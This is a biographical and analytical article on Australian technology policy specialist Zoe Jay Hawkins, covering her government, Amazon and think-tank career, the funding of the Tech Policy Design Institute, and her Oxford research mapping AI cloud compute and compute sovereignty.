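# Zoe Jay Hawkins: career in technology policy and research on AI compute

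## Who is Zoe Jay Hawkins, and what did she do before joining ANU?

Zoe Jay Hawkins is an Australian technology policy specialist who studies where the world's AI compute is and who controls it. AI compute means the specialised chips used to train and run AI systems, and the data centres that house them. She is co-founder and deputy executive director of the Tech Policy Design Institute (TPDi), an independent non-profit think tank. Before that, she was head of policy design at its predecessor, the Tech Policy Design Centre at the Australian National University (ANU). Before joining ANU, she worked for a security think tank, the Australian government and Amazon.

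Much of Hawkins's career is documented only in short biographies that she or her employers supplied, such as the Oxford Internet Institute's *Zoe Jay Hawkins* and her author page at The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. The evidence is firmer for her Oxford dates, which come from the university itself, and for her think-tank articles, which carry her name. Her government work is harder to check because Australian strategies and bills go out under the name of a minister or department, so the official papers are good evidence of what each one did but don't show who worked on it.

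Two other sources help with the later dates. Young Australians in International Affairs (2023), a youth foreign policy organisation, interviewed her in December 2023, and Issa (2025), in *Meet the Women Shaping Tech Policy in Australia*, reported the launch of TPDi. The dates below for her early posts are those of work she published or contributed to, not her start or end dates.

| Date | Post |
|---|---|
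| Undated, before the next post | Research assistant, Centre for International Security Studies, University of Sydney |
| April to June 2017 | Analyst, Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) |
| 2017 to 2021 | Australian government: foreign policy, innovation, communications |
| Ended by September 2022 | Amazon, digital policy for Australia and New Zealand |
| September 2022 to September 2023 | Master's student, Oxford Internet Institute |
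| December 2023 | At work on an Oxford research project about AI infrastructure |
| Before January 2025 | Head of policy design, Tech Policy Design Centre, ANU |
| November 2024 to October 2025 | Research associate, Oxford Internet Institute |
| From 20 January 2025 | Co-founder of TPDi, first as chief strategy officer, later as deputy executive director |

### Sydney and ASPI

Hawkins has a Bachelor of International and Global Studies from the University of Sydney and also studied for a time at the University of California, Los Angeles. What looks like her earliest biography, *Zoe Hawkins*, from the Sydney foreign policy think tank the Lowy Institute, dates from her time as a research assistant at the University of Sydney's Centre for International Security Studies. She was then completing a Master of International Security at Sydney and listed her interests as cyber security, drones and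 the future of warfare. Later accounts of her education, including the Lowy Institute's more recent biography, *Zoe Jay Hawkins*, include only the bachelor's degree and a master's from Oxford, so she may never have finished the Sydney master's.

At the centre, she assessed the policy implications for Project Q, a study of what quantum technology might mean for international security. The University of Sydney's *Our projects* lists James Der Derian as the project's principal investigator and the political scientist Alexander Wendt as a member of the team.

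She had also been an intern at ASPI, a think tank that the Australian government set up and partly funds but that operates as an independent company. She returned as an analyst in its International Cyber Policy Centre, a post confirmed in the author notes to a paper by Feakin, Nevill and Hawkins. By the time that paper appeared, Tobias Feakin had left his job as the centre's director to become Australia's first Ambassador for Cyber Affairs.

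Her best-documented work at ASPI is a review of the government's 2016 Cyber Security Strategy, a four-year, roughly A$230 million plan with 83 outcomes. In April 2017 the government published its first progress report on the plan. Hawkins and Nevill (2017) responded in *2016 Cyber Security Strategy* with a comment on "the perils of self-assessment". At the end of May they released a full evaluation, for which they consulted businesses, academics and officials and examined the budget papers.

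The government counted six outcomes as achieved. Hawkins and Nevill counted four, according to iTnews' *Barely any progress made on Australia's cyber security strategy*. They judged another 20 to be on track, and 22 to need more attention if they were to be finished in the four years. On 14 no work had begun, and for 11 there was no way to tell. (That leaves 12, which iTnews did not classify.)

Hawkins and Nevill were more worried by the lack of a visible plan than by the slow pace. The government expected companies to lead on parts of the strategy but had not told them what to do or by when, and nobody was collecting data on whether the strategy was making Australia more secure. They wanted annual action plans with deadlines and measurable outcomes, and regular meetings where government and business leaders would shape those plans.

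They were also sceptical about the strategy's funding. In *Execution and evolution* (2017), their summary of the review for The Strategist, they pointed out that most of the funding had been moved from the defence budget. New funding for the strategy came to only A$400,000 in 2017–18 and A$5.4 million the year after. Related programmes received nearly A$500 million in new money over four years, but most of that went to building up the cyber security industry and its workforce. The prime minister's department, which had to carry out key parts of the strategy, got no comparable increase.

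One year is early to judge a four-year plan, and "four out of 83" sounds worse than it was, since another 20 were on track. Hawkins and Nevill themselves attribute part of the delay to the 2016 election and the departmental reshuffle that followed. Their criticism of the missing timelines is stronger, because companies could not plan their own share of the work without them.

Hawkins was the sole author of another ASPI report, *Securing Democracy in the Digital Age*, which took the 2016 US presidential campaign as its case study. She argued that interference threatened both election infrastructure, through hacking, and public debate, through false stories. According to the TJ Ryan Foundation, a Queensland research group, she found that Facebook users engaged more with fake news than with mainstream news in the last days before the vote. She wanted Australia to build cyber security into its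 electoral systems. She was more tentative about false stories, telling the news agency AAP, in SBS News' *Digital attacks can undermine democracy*, that the country needed to think ahead about how to limit them while protecting free speech.

Australians vote in federal elections with pencil and paper, so hacked voting machines were a smaller danger there than in the United States, although electoral rolls and the transmission of results still depend on computers. The argument about public debate applies more easily to Australia. Hawkins described votes as the product of an "information ecosystem", and the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Soft Cyber Threats to Australian Election Processes* later cited her on this when discussing how disinformation can sway an election without anyone tampering with ballots.

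### Three pieces of government work

Hawkins then went to work for the government she had been assessing, both as a public servant and as a ministerial adviser. In Australia, public servants work for a department, must be politically impartial, and normally stay on when the government changes. Advisers work in the minister's private office, may be openly partisan, and usually lose their jobs when the minister goes. They cannot direct public servants on their own authority, but they have influence because they are close to the minister. They comment on what the department sends the minister, relay the minister's wishes to the department, and deal with companies, campaigners and other ministers' offices when a proposal runs into trouble.

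According to The Conversation, Hawkins "led the development" of two national strategies and one law. A conference biography, *Zoe Hawkins*, says she developed "national strategies and legislation" but doesn't mention leading the work, and her Oxford biography uses "oversaw" for the law. The weaker descriptions of her role are safer to use.

The first of the three was the International Cyber Engagement Strategy of 2017, Australia's first statement of what it wanted from other countries on issues from digital trade and cybercrime to human rights online. It was a policy document and created no legal duties. The foreign minister, Julie Bishop, set out its contents in a speech, *Launch of Australia's International Cyber Engagement Strategy*. Australia had already admitted that it could attack other people's networks, and the strategy gave more detail on how it authorises and uses these offensive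 cyber capabilities. Bishop wanted the added detail to make clear that such tools must stay within domestic and international law. She also added A$10 million to a A$4 million programme for improving cyber security in the Indo-Pacific, and promised an industry advisory group that would meet twice a year. A few months earlier, one of Hawkins and Nevill's main complaints about the domestic strategy had been that companies did not know what the government was planning.

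Hawkins can't have worked on the strategy for long, because she was still publishing as an ASPI analyst at the start of June 2017 and it came out before the year ended. The RSA Conference's speaker biography, *Tobias Feakin*, credits Feakin, her former director at ASPI, with leading its creation. Both claims could be true in different senses. Feakin and Johanna Weaver, who went on to found the ANU centre, write in *Cyber diplomacy* that one small section of the foreign affairs department supported him when he became ambassador in January 2017. In a team that small, a new recruit could well have run the drafting while the ambassador was responsible for the document.

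The second strategy, the Department of Industry, Innovation and Science's *Australia's Tech Future*, covered the domestic digital economy. The Australian Government released it on 19 December 2018 to replace a strategy from 2011. The new strategy had four themes: people's digital skills, government services, digital infrastructure and data, and the regulatory and security setting. In *Setting the agenda for Australia's tech future*, the industry minister, Karen Andrews, promised that it would help develop the nation's digital skills and show businesses how to save time and money.

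Outside reaction was cooler. InnovationAus' *Digital strategy quietly unveiled* said the document took 18 months and three ministers to produce. Its 50 pages described broad outcomes and listed existing programmes, but contained no specific recommendations or policy changes. iTnews' *Australia finally gets a new digital economy strategy* said the work took 15 months. On either figure, it had begun by about September 2017, when Hawkins had left ASPI at most a few months earlier and was probably still working mainly on the cyber strategy. If she led the development of the digital economy strategy, she most likely took over partway through.

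The Online Safety Act 2021 had far more practical effect than either strategy, and here the Oxford Internet Institute specifies that Hawkins worked as adviser to the communications minister. The Act is the main law under which Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, can order material to be removed from the internet. The Australian House of Representatives' *Online Safety Bill 2021 Explanatory Memorandum* (2021) describes a framework that would keep the working provisions of a 2015 law and build on them. The Senate passed the bill on 22 June 2021. In *Keeping Australians Safe Online*, the minister, Paul Fletcher (2021), listed the law's targets as the cyberbullying of children, toxic abuse, harmful content and the sharing of intimate images without consent. The Act also strengthened the commissioner's powers to find out who was behind an anonymous account.

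The largest addition was a scheme for adults. Fletcher (2022), in *Online Safety Act now in force and leading the way*, called it a world first when the law took effect on 23 January 2022. An adult targeted by serious abuse complains first to the platform. If the platform leaves the material up for 48 hours, the commissioner can order its removal, normally within 24 hours.

Parliament has since changed the law. The December 2024 version of the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Online Safety Act 2021* (2021) includes a 2024 amendment that set a minimum age of 16 for accounts on many social media platforms. Delia Rickard made 67 recommendations in a separate independent review of the Act, and ministers responded to them in the Australian Government's *Government Response to the Independent Review of the Online Safety Act 2021* (2026).

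"Oversaw" is a plausible word for what an adviser does with a bill like this. The department works out the policy and parliamentary counsel write the clauses, while the adviser follows the whole process for the minister and settles whatever doesn't need his decision. An adviser has real influence over the bill without being its author, and others in the minister's office and the department will have shared that influence. Her OECD biography, *Zoe Hawkins*, refers to "Cabinet Ministers" in the plural, so she evidently advised at least one other minister.

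### Amazon

Hawkins moved from government to Amazon's international public policy team, which deals with governments over laws and regulation. She managed its digital policy strategy in Australia and New Zealand, which covered 15 retail businesses, according to the conference biography. She had left that job by September 2022, when she began at Oxford. If she stayed with the minister until the Online Safety Act passed, she was at Amazon for little more than a year.

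She also represented Amazon in international bodies, including the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017 so that companies could help one another keep terrorist material off their services. Its best-known tool is a shared database of digital fingerprints. Once one member identifies a terrorist video, the others can use its fingerprint to detect copies without sharing the video itself. Google's Samantha Yorke explained the reasoning for such efforts in *Working together to combat terrorists online*, written after a regional meeting in Jakarta where participants from Australia and New Zealand agreed that none of them could deal with the problem alone.

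Saxton, the speakers' agency that represents Hawkins, says in *Zoe Hawkins* that she also helped develop Australia's Online Safety Codes and brokered a policy collaboration between Netflix, Disney, Amazon's Prime Video and the Australian streaming service Stan. The agency does not explain what the streaming companies agreed on or which job she held at the time.

The codes come out of the Online Safety Act, under which industry groups draft rules for their own part of the internet and the eSafety Commissioner either registers them or imposes a standard instead. Since industry does the drafting, Hawkins probably worked on the codes while at Amazon. If so, after helping to make the law in the minister's office, she helped to write the rules under it on the side of the companies that would have to follow them. Such moves are common in technology policy, where few people know both sides well,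 but they are also why readers of a think tank's work want to know who pays for it. Amazon was one of the companies that later funded TPDi, as Issa reported at its launch.

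## What was her role at the ANU centre, and how did it become an independent institute?

Hawkins was head of policy design at the Tech Policy Design Centre (TPDC) for less than a year. She joined after ANU made the centre permanent in February 2024, and the university cut the centre's funding later that year. In January 2025 she launched its successor, TPDi, with Johanna Weaver, who had founded the centre, and Sunita Kumar. The new institute is outside the university and receives funding from the federal government and some of the world's largest technology companies.

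### Weaver's centre

Weaver was a commercial litigator before becoming a diplomat. In an interview with auDA, the body that runs Australia's .au internet addresses, she traced her interest in technology to *Code 2.0*, in which the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argues that people can change how technology works. She went on to lead the foreign affairs department's Cyber Affairs Branch, where she worked closely with the cyber ambassador, Feakin, according to Policy Forum's *Johanna Weaver*. Since Feakin had also been Hawkins's director at ASPI, Weaver and Hawkins may well have known each other long before ANU.

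Until June 2021 Weaver was Australia's chief cyber negotiator at the United Nations. The talks covered how existing international rules apply in cyberspace, and every decision needed the agreement of all 193 members. She told auDA she was especially proud of Australia's part in securing recognition that the laws of war cover digital technology used in armed conflict. The job gave her the idea for the centre, because every government she met was struggling to make policy as fast as the technology changed.

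The centre was founded in 2021, as Startup Daily's *Atlassian and government back tech policy think tank after ANU cans it* (2025) reports. The vice-chancellor, Brian Schmidt, announced the centre and Weaver's appointment on 10 September 2021, in ANU's *VC's update* (2021), and the centre published a major report in May 2022. The university's magazine, ANU Reporter, dates the pilot to September 2022, four months after that report, and probably got the year wrong.

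Julie Bishop, who as foreign minister had launched the cyber strategy Hawkins worked on, was by then ANU's chancellor. She welcomed the centre as an example of the university taking national leadership, according to InnovationAus' *Former diplomat to head ANU tech policy centre*.

Much of the centre's early work was about how governments make technology policy in general. For *Tending the Tech-Ecosystem*, a May 2022 report sponsored by Microsoft, Weaver and her co-authors interviewed 32 senior people from regulators, government, industry and civil society, and compared 14 jurisdictions. They proposed a specialist cabinet committee advised by a panel of outside experts, according to ANU's *Major report calls for new tech regulation model* (2022).

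Microsoft and ANU also paid for the follow-up, *Cultivating Coordination*. In it, Weaver complained that privacy, cyber security and digital identity each had their own minister, department and approval process, which led to duplicated work and gaps in the law. *Cultivating Coordination* recommended a regular meeting of ministers before proposals went to Cabinet, instead of the cabinet committee. ANU Reporter's *Better coordination of tech policy urgently needed* lists two other recommendations: a coordination council with its own office, and a bigger role for an existing forum of digital regulators.

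The centre also built the Tech Policy Atlas, a free database of technology laws and policies. When Eco Voice published *Tech Policy Design Centre Launches Mission to Map the World’s Technology Policy*, the Atlas covered 36 countries and had more than 2,000 entries. Users can submit additions, which the centre's staff check. The centre also produced a podcast, Tech Mirror, and an online Tech Policy Design Kit with plain-language guides to subjects such as semiconductors and quantum computing.

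The kit gives some idea of what the centre meant by "policy design". Weaver told Riley in *Tech Policy Design Kit gets a workshop test run* that public servants often misunderstood how a technology worked, while companies sometimes got involved too late to change more than details. She wanted both sides to start from the same basic knowledge, and hoped the kit would help smaller Australian firms that had no staff for dealing with government. Hawkins suited this work because she had experience in both government and industry.

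### Hawkins's year at ANU

ANU (2024) announced on 7 February that the centre was permanent. It moved into the College of Law and planned more research and what the university called Australia's first dedicated technology policy curriculum. How's *Tech Policy Design Centre proves its worth to ANU* reported that the change was meant to help meet "overwhelming demand" for expertise. The centre could now hire, and Hawkins became head of policy design. The Lowy Institute gives her that title and says she was also an expert researcher for OECD.AI, the artificial intelligence policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development.

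It's much harder to establish what she led. The centre made a written submission to the Senate's 2024 inquiry into AI, listed as number 68 in Parliament of Australia's *Appendix 1*. It also gave evidence at a public hearing on 20 May, where Senator Fatima Payman asked about a New York law on independent audits of AI systems (probably New York City's rule that employers must have automated hiring tools checked for bias). The centre replied in writing four weeks later. Parliament's lists name only the organisation, so they don't show how much of this, if any, Hawkins wrote.

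The centre's largest project that year was a study, paid for by the communications department, of whether Australia's telephone and internet networks could withstand disasters and breakdowns. The researchers consulted more than 200 people and organisations and rated the sector "developing", the second of five levels, according to ANU Reporter's *New report shows pathway to telecommunications resilience in Australia*. This rating means the basic protections exist, but companies and governments need to coordinate better.

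Hawkins can't have set this project up, because ANU (2022) announced it in November 2022, when she was a student at Oxford. She also isn't an author of the companion volume, *Telecommunications sector risk and resilience profile* (Curtis and Harpley, 2024), which covered the gaps and wider risks. She may have helped with the project in its final months.

Hawkins may also have worked on the new curriculum. Weaver told Women Love Tech that a pilot course would start in April, with four modules that year and four the next. It was for public servants, technology company staff who deal with government, and the engineers who build the products. Students would role-play a live dispute, such as what to do about misinformation, from the side of government or industry. Hawkins had experience of both sides, but again no source links her to the courses by name.

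### From closure to TPDi

The permanent centre lasted less than eleven months. In October 2024 ANU announced that it might cut up to 600 jobs. Soon afterwards, staff at the centre learned that it would close at the end of the month, according to Capital Brief's *ANU axes tech policy centre as financial troubles bite*. The university faced a A$250 million operating deficit, which Capital Brief blamed on years of financial mismanagement, made worse by the pandemic's effect on income from international students.

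The closure is weak evidence about the quality of the centre's work. Brookes, in *Funding cuts rip through ANU innovation initiatives*, listed it among the initiatives hit by A$55 million in cuts to innovation funding, which also affected health and medical research and left a data science centre in doubt. Some of those projects had always relied on discretionary money. The technology policy centre moved into the law college when it became permanent, but its budget was evidently still not secure.

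Weaver called the closure the "end of a chapter" and said the work would continue elsewhere. TPDi opened in Canberra on 20 January 2025. Weaver became chief executive, Hawkins chief strategy officer and Kumar chief operating officer. Issa describes Kumar as an award-winning entrepreneur, and The Global Woman Leader's *3 Women Form Australia's First Independent Tech Policy Think Tank* (2025) credits her with decades of experience in operations, governance and managing people.

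TPDi describes itself as Australia's first independent, non-partisan think tank for technology policy. ASPI was publishing on cyber policy years earlier, when Hawkins worked there, so the claim is true only if it means a think tank that works solely on technology policy. Startup Daily contrasted TPDi with the Tech Council of Australia, which lobbies for the industry. The publication reported that Weaver saw a need for a body that considered technology's effects on society, security and the environment as well as the economy.

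Hawkins's title has since changed to co-founder and deputy executive director, according to her OECD biography and a speaker profile from The Hatchery that was online in June 2026. Both also list her as a research associate at Oxford, a post that ended in October 2025, so she had the new title by then if the profiles were accurate when written. By March 2026 TPDi had a separate head of strategy, Meredith Hodgman, whom Audible lists as a guest on Tech Mirror. There is no sign that Hawkins had left or changed jobs again by late 2026.

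ANU had appointed a nine-member advisory board for the centre in February 2024, and seven of its members also took up roles at TPDi. The other two, Rory Medcalf and Anthony Connolly, each ran a part of ANU.

| Person | Background | On ANU centre's board | Role at TPDi's launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kate Pounder | Former chief executive, Tech Council of Australia | Yes | Board |
| Tobias Feakin | Former cyber ambassador | Yes | Board |
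| David Masters | Global head of policy, Atlassian | Yes | Board |
| Julie Inman Grant | eSafety Commissioner | Yes | Special adviser |
| Rod Sims | Former chair, Australian Competition and Consumer Commission | Yes | Special adviser |
| Brett Solomon | Co-founder, digital rights group Access Now | Yes | Special adviser |
| Elanor Huntington | Executive at CSIRO, the national science agency | Yes | Special adviser |
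| Audrey Tang | Taiwan's first digital minister | No | Special adviser |
| Frances Haugen | Facebook whistleblower | No | Special adviser |

### Who pays, and does it matter?

The money comes through a Tech Policy Design Fund. Its founding contributors included the federal departments of Finance and of Industry, Science and Resources, as well as the Australian Computer Society, a professional association for technology workers. The corporate contributors were Adobe, Amazon, Apple, Atlassian, Microsoft and Salesforce. In *Tech titans and govt seed Canberra think tank*, Brookes presented them all as stepping in after the university's money "ran dry".

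These funders have a lot at stake in what TPDi studies, because governments are deciding how to regulate the companies and the departments have their own policies to defend. Hawkins's past job at Amazon is a further complication, since her research on AI compute measures, among other things, the data centres of Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest cloud providers.

Weaver says mixed funding "safeguards our independence by preventing capture by any single group". She told Startup Daily that TPDi would draw on government, industry, philanthropy and charities. An institute with many backers can risk displeasing one of them. The centre's own history supports her on the danger of relying on one backer, because it closed when the institution it depended on heavily ran short of money.

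Her answer works less well where the backers want the same thing. Six technology companies may compete with each other and still all prefer lighter regulation. Government funding doesn't necessarily counter that preference. In *Speech at Tech Policy Design Institute Fund launch*, the industry minister, Ayres, told guests at an event hosted by Salesforce that Australia "must lean in hard to the opportunity" of new technology. He also said that unions and civil society should have a say, and that he wanted evidence people could argue with. Paul Fletcher, the former communications minister behind the Online Safety Act, was among the guests.

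How well the mix of funders protects TPDi depends on how much each one gives, and the launch coverage named the funders but not the amounts. The funders reported in January 2025 included no charity or philanthropic foundation, although Weaver said the full list of founding members would follow on 10 February.

The board is a weaker point in TPDi's independence than the list of donors. Two of the three reported board members have close ties to the companies TPDi writes about: Masters works for Atlassian, one of the funders, and Pounder used to run the industry's lobby group. The people with a record of confronting those companies, such as Haugen, Sims and Inman Grant, are special advisers, who can object to decisions that the board normally has the power to make.

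Outside criticism of these arrangements is hard to find. Startup Daily and Information Age quoted no critics in their coverage of the launch, and the Australian Computer Society, which publishes Information Age, is a funder. The centre already received corporate money when it was part of ANU, as Microsoft sponsored its reports. Hawkins's Oxford research on AI infrastructure was under way by December 2023, more than a year before TPDi announced Amazon's support, so that support can't explain why she took up the subject.

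## What did Hawkins do at Oxford, and what did the work with Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu find?

At Oxford, Hawkins took a one-year master's degree and joined a small team that maps the data centres behind AI. The team studies the public cloud, which is computing power that companies rent out on demand to anyone. It found that the big public clouds have no AI chips in most countries, and that most of the countries with these chips rely on foreign companies to run them.

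### The Oxford record and the team

Hawkins studied for an MSc in Social Science of the Internet at the Oxford Internet Institute (OII) from September 2022 to September 2023. She researched how content moderation relates to international relations. An OII profile written while she was a student also links her to a project on where AI data centres are and who owns them, so she probably took up that subject before she finished the degree.

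She returned as a research associate from November 2024 to October 2025, alongside her work in Australia. The Oxford Internet Institute lists no doctoral study and no later post.

Vili Lehdonvirta, who leads the team, is an economic sociologist and former software developer who studied online labour platforms before turning to cloud computing. He was a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute until July 2025, according to the institute's *Professor Vili Lehdonvirta*, and is Professor of Technology Policy at Aalto University in Finland. His research group at the two universities has been called the Digital Economic Security Lab since 2024. The European Research Council and the Dieter Schwarz Foundation fund it. The institute's *Digital Economic Security Lab (DIESL)* lists Hawkins as a visiting member.

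Boxi Wu, the doctoral student of the three, belongs to the 2024 cohort and worked on the AI infrastructure project as a researcher, according to the Grand Union Doctoral Training Partnership's *Boxi Wu*. Wu previously worked on AI ethics and safety at Google DeepMind, according to the OECD's *Boxi Wu*. Like Hawkins, Wu had worked for a company whose data centres the team counts. This poses little risk to the results, because the counts come from public information that others can check.

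### American or Chinese clouds

In their first joint paper, Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins (2023) asked why some countries host mostly American cloud data centres and others mostly Chinese ones. They posted it as a working paper in December 2023 and later revised and retitled it. The Review of International Political Economy published the final version in April 2025 as *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world*.

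The term in the title comes from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. A government "weaponises" interdependence when it spies on other countries through a network they rely on, or cuts them off from it. Under the Cloud Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data from American companies wherever the data centre is, and China's National Intelligence Law may give Chinese authorities similar power. A country's choice of cloud provider therefore also determines which government it will be exposed to.

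In October 2023 the team went through the websites and customer interfaces of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. They recorded every "availability zone", a unit of roughly one to three large data centres. They found 526 zones, including 73 in the United States and 137 in mainland China. The other 316 were in 37 countries and territories, and American companies owned 219 of them.

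Lehdonvirta and colleagues then used logistic regression, a statistical method for either-or outcomes, to estimate the probability *p* that a zone in a given country is American rather than Chinese:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{imports} + \beta_2\,\text{exports} + \beta_3\,\text{cooperation} + \beta_4\,\text{conflict}$$

The trade terms compare a country's trade with the United States to its trade with China. The cooperation term is positive for NATO members and other formal US allies, and negative for members and observers of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security bloc that includes China. The conflict term is positive if the country has opposed the United States in a military dispute since 1990, and negative if it has opposed China.

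For a country that is average on all four measures, the published coefficients imply about a 70% chance that a given zone is American. Shifting the country's imports one standard deviation towards the United States raises the chance to about 78%. The same shift in cooperation raises it to 76%, and a shift towards conflict with the United States lowers it to 61%. Exports made no clear difference. Taiwan imports much more from China than from the United States, yet all its big cloud data centres were American.

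Lehdonvirta and colleagues found that countries in conflict with the United States or China had fewer of that power's data centres. This result matters most for the argument, because we would expect more data centres if Washington and Beijing were pushing their clouds onto countries they wanted to pressure. Lehdonvirta and colleagues concluded that governments avoid the clouds of hostile powers. That's plausible, but the pattern would look the same if American companies avoided hostile countries for commercial reasons or because their own government wanted them to.

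The sample is also small. When the team allowed for unexplained differences between individual countries, the effects kept the same direction but were no longer statistically significant. The conflict data end in 2014, and data from a single point in time can't show whether trade attracts data centres or the reverse.

### Compute North, Compute South and Compute Desert

The team also recorded which AI chips customers could rent in each place. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins (2024) used these records to ask which governments could regulate AI through the hardware. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to see, but a data centre has a fixed location. A government could, for example, require developers to pass an audit before they train a model there.

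This time the team counted cloud regions, each a cluster of data centres that a provider offers as one location. The six providers had 187 regions in 39 countries, with Hong Kong counted separately from mainland China. The team checked each region for five Nvidia chips: the H100 (2023), the A100 (2020), the V100 (2017), and two versions that Nvidia made for China to get around American export controls. No provider offered either Chinese version.

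Lehdonvirta and colleagues then sorted countries by the best chip on offer:

- **Compute North** (17 countries): at least one region with A100s or H100s, which suit training new AI models.
- **Compute South** (13 countries): nothing better than V100s, which are slow for training but adequate for running finished models.
- **Compute Desert** (everyone else): no AI chips in these public clouds. Nine of these countries had cloud regions without the chips, and the rest had no regions at all.

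China had more regions with AI chips than the United States, 27 to 22. But China had none of the nine regions with H100s; eight were in the United States and one was in the Netherlands. Only one of Australia's three regions with AI chips offered A100s, but that was enough to place the country in the Compute North.

The names fit loosely, since the Compute South includes Switzerland and Taiwan, whose company TSMC dominates the manufacture of advanced chips. By the paper's own country figures, the United States, Israel, Italy and Sweden all had more regions with A100s than with V100s, though Lehdonvirta and colleagues mistakenly write that only the United States did.

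To explain the pattern, the team interviewed five researchers, three people from the cloud providers and two from policy, all found through the team's professional networks. Export controls explain why China lacked the best chips but not why most other countries did too. One interviewee said that very few customers do groundbreaking AI development, so providers want "a few super units" instead of spreading capacity everywhere. Developers abroad can usually send their training work to the United States with little loss of performance. Distance matters more for running a model, because a voice assistant, for instance, feels slow if the server is far away. That would explain why older chips are spread more evenly around the world.

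This explanation makes it harder to regulate AI through location. If developers can easily train their models abroad, they can also avoid a host country whose rules they dislike. Sweden, which had one suitable region in 2023, could set conditions for training there, but a developer could go to Ireland or the United States instead. The power to regulate training therefore belongs mainly to countries with a lot of compute, or to groups of countries that agree on the same rules. Avoidance is a smaller problem for rules on running AI, since companies have reasons to run models close to their users.

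A country in the Compute South or the Compute Desert may still have access to AI compute, because its researchers and companies can rent chips abroad. But its government has no authority over the place where those chips are.

### Three levels of compute sovereignty

*Compute North vs. Compute South* left out who owns the data centres, and its authors named this as a gap for later research. Hawkins took it up as first author of the next paper. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, split the question of whether a country controls its AI compute into three levels:

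1. How much AI compute is on the country's territory?
2. What is the nationality of the companies that own the data centres?
3. What is the nationality of the companies that sell the chips inside them?

The answers can differ sharply for the same country. In October 2023, Thailand had three cloud regions, two of them with V100s. At the first level, it had some AI compute, which was enough to run models but poorly suited to training them. All its big cloud data centres belonged to Chinese companies, so at the second level it depended on China. The V100s came from Nvidia, so at the third level it depended on the United States. Thailand could regulate the sites, China could pressure the owners, and the United States could restrict the supply of better chips.

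Which level matters most depends on what a government fears. A hospital system that must keep running during a crisis has reason to want the data centre nearby, while the owner's nationality matters more to a ministry worried about foreign access to its files. Hawkins and colleagues add that hosting data centres within a country makes supply more secure but uses more energy, water and land.

The new census covered nine providers with about 70% of the world market. It kept the original six and added three European companies, Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud. The table compares its results, as reported in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, with those of the first census.

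| | October 2023 census | 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Providers | 6 | 9 |
| Cloud regions | 187 | 225 |
| Regions with AI chips | 101 | 132 |
| Countries with AI chips | 30 | 33 |
| Countries with chips suited to training | 17 | 24 |
| Countries with chips suited only to running models | 13 | 9 |
| Regions with AI chips: United States | 22 | 26 |
| Regions with AI chips: China | 27 | 22 |
| Regions with AI chips: European Union | 9 | 27 |

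The EU's 2023 figure of nine is the sum of its member countries' figures. The paper gives 11, apparently because its EU total includes Switzerland and Turkey.

The table isn't a reliable measure of growth over the two years, because some of Europe's increase must come from the three added European providers. In 2023 Argentina, Chile and Peru each had a region with V100s, but in the 2025 paper Brazil is the only South American country with any AI compute. China's number also fell. Providers may have retired old chips, or the team may have changed which chips it counts, but the totals alone aren't enough to tell which.

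ITPro reports that only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had AI data centres run by domestic companies. That result depends partly on which providers the team chose to include in its census. The team added the European companies, which are not major providers globally, because they matter in their own region and European governments want to support them. It added no comparable companies from India, Japan or South Korea, so those countries could not have been counted as having domestically run AI data centres. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that smaller local providers outside the census may contribute meaningfully to their home markets.

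The third level also leaves out where the chips are made. Most come from Nvidia, which designs them in the United States, but manufacturers in Taiwan produce the vast majority. The United States therefore depends on Taiwan for manufacturing, even though it does well at all three levels.

### How much can a count of cloud regions show?

A cloud region with a few dozen chips counts the same as one with tens of thousands. Cloud providers treat chip numbers as highly confidential, and none of the ten interviewees could or would give any. The interviewees generally agreed that American regions probably had more chips of any given type than regions elsewhere, so counting regions most likely understates the American lead.

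Other figures suggest that counting regions greatly understates the US lead. The United States had 26 of the 132 regions with AI chips, or about 20%, but the market research firm Synergy Research Group puts the US share of the world's computing capacity at 54%. The two figures cover different sets of data centres, so they aren't directly comparable, but a count of regions is clearly a poor guide to how much compute a country has.

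The census also leaves out government supercomputers and the private clusters that companies such as Meta build for their own use. Finland, for example, falls in the Compute Desert because it had no AI chips in the six public clouds in 2023, but it hosts LUMI, a European supercomputer with 11,912 graphics processors. The first census also left out Google's own AI chips, which the team thought were probably a significant fraction of all AI compute.

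Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, object to the focus on location itself. They cite *Compute North vs. Compute South* as research that maps compute by territory without considering a government's other grounds for claiming authority, such as the nationality of the company that operates the data centre. In their dataset of 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States, American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the total by investment value, which Richardson and colleagues use as a rough measure of computing capacity.

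The objection is fair to the 2024 paper, but not to the team's work as a whole. The team's first paper was about ownership, and the second level of *AI Compute Sovereignty* deals with this problem. The levels don't show how much control each government has. As Richardson and colleagues point out, several governments can claim authority over one data centre, and which one prevails depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and international agreements. The levels also ignore size, and the difference between 18% and 48% shows how much size can matter. Richardson and colleagues' data are also incomplete, since they could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects, which made up 36% of the value.

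The OECD now uses the team's method in its own work. Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues (2025), with Hawkins as third author, describe it in an OECD working paper, *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* reports that in the 2023 data, 13 member countries had public cloud compute suited to training AI and another four had compute suited only to running it. It says the method's main limitation is that it does not measure how much compute is available, and that the results are not a definitive measure of a country's success.

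The OECD has since automated the count and updates it regularly. The new version covers seven providers, down to the level of availability zones. It doesn't yet include Huawei, so it undercounts Chinese clouds. It includes many more kinds of chip, among them Google's and Amazon's own, and sorts them into four tiers. The V100 now ranks as good enough to adapt an existing model as well as run one. The top tier is so broad that a zone where customers can rent an A100, a chip from 2020, gets the same rating as one with Nvidia's much newer B300.

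## What has she argued about AI sovereignty and technology regulation?

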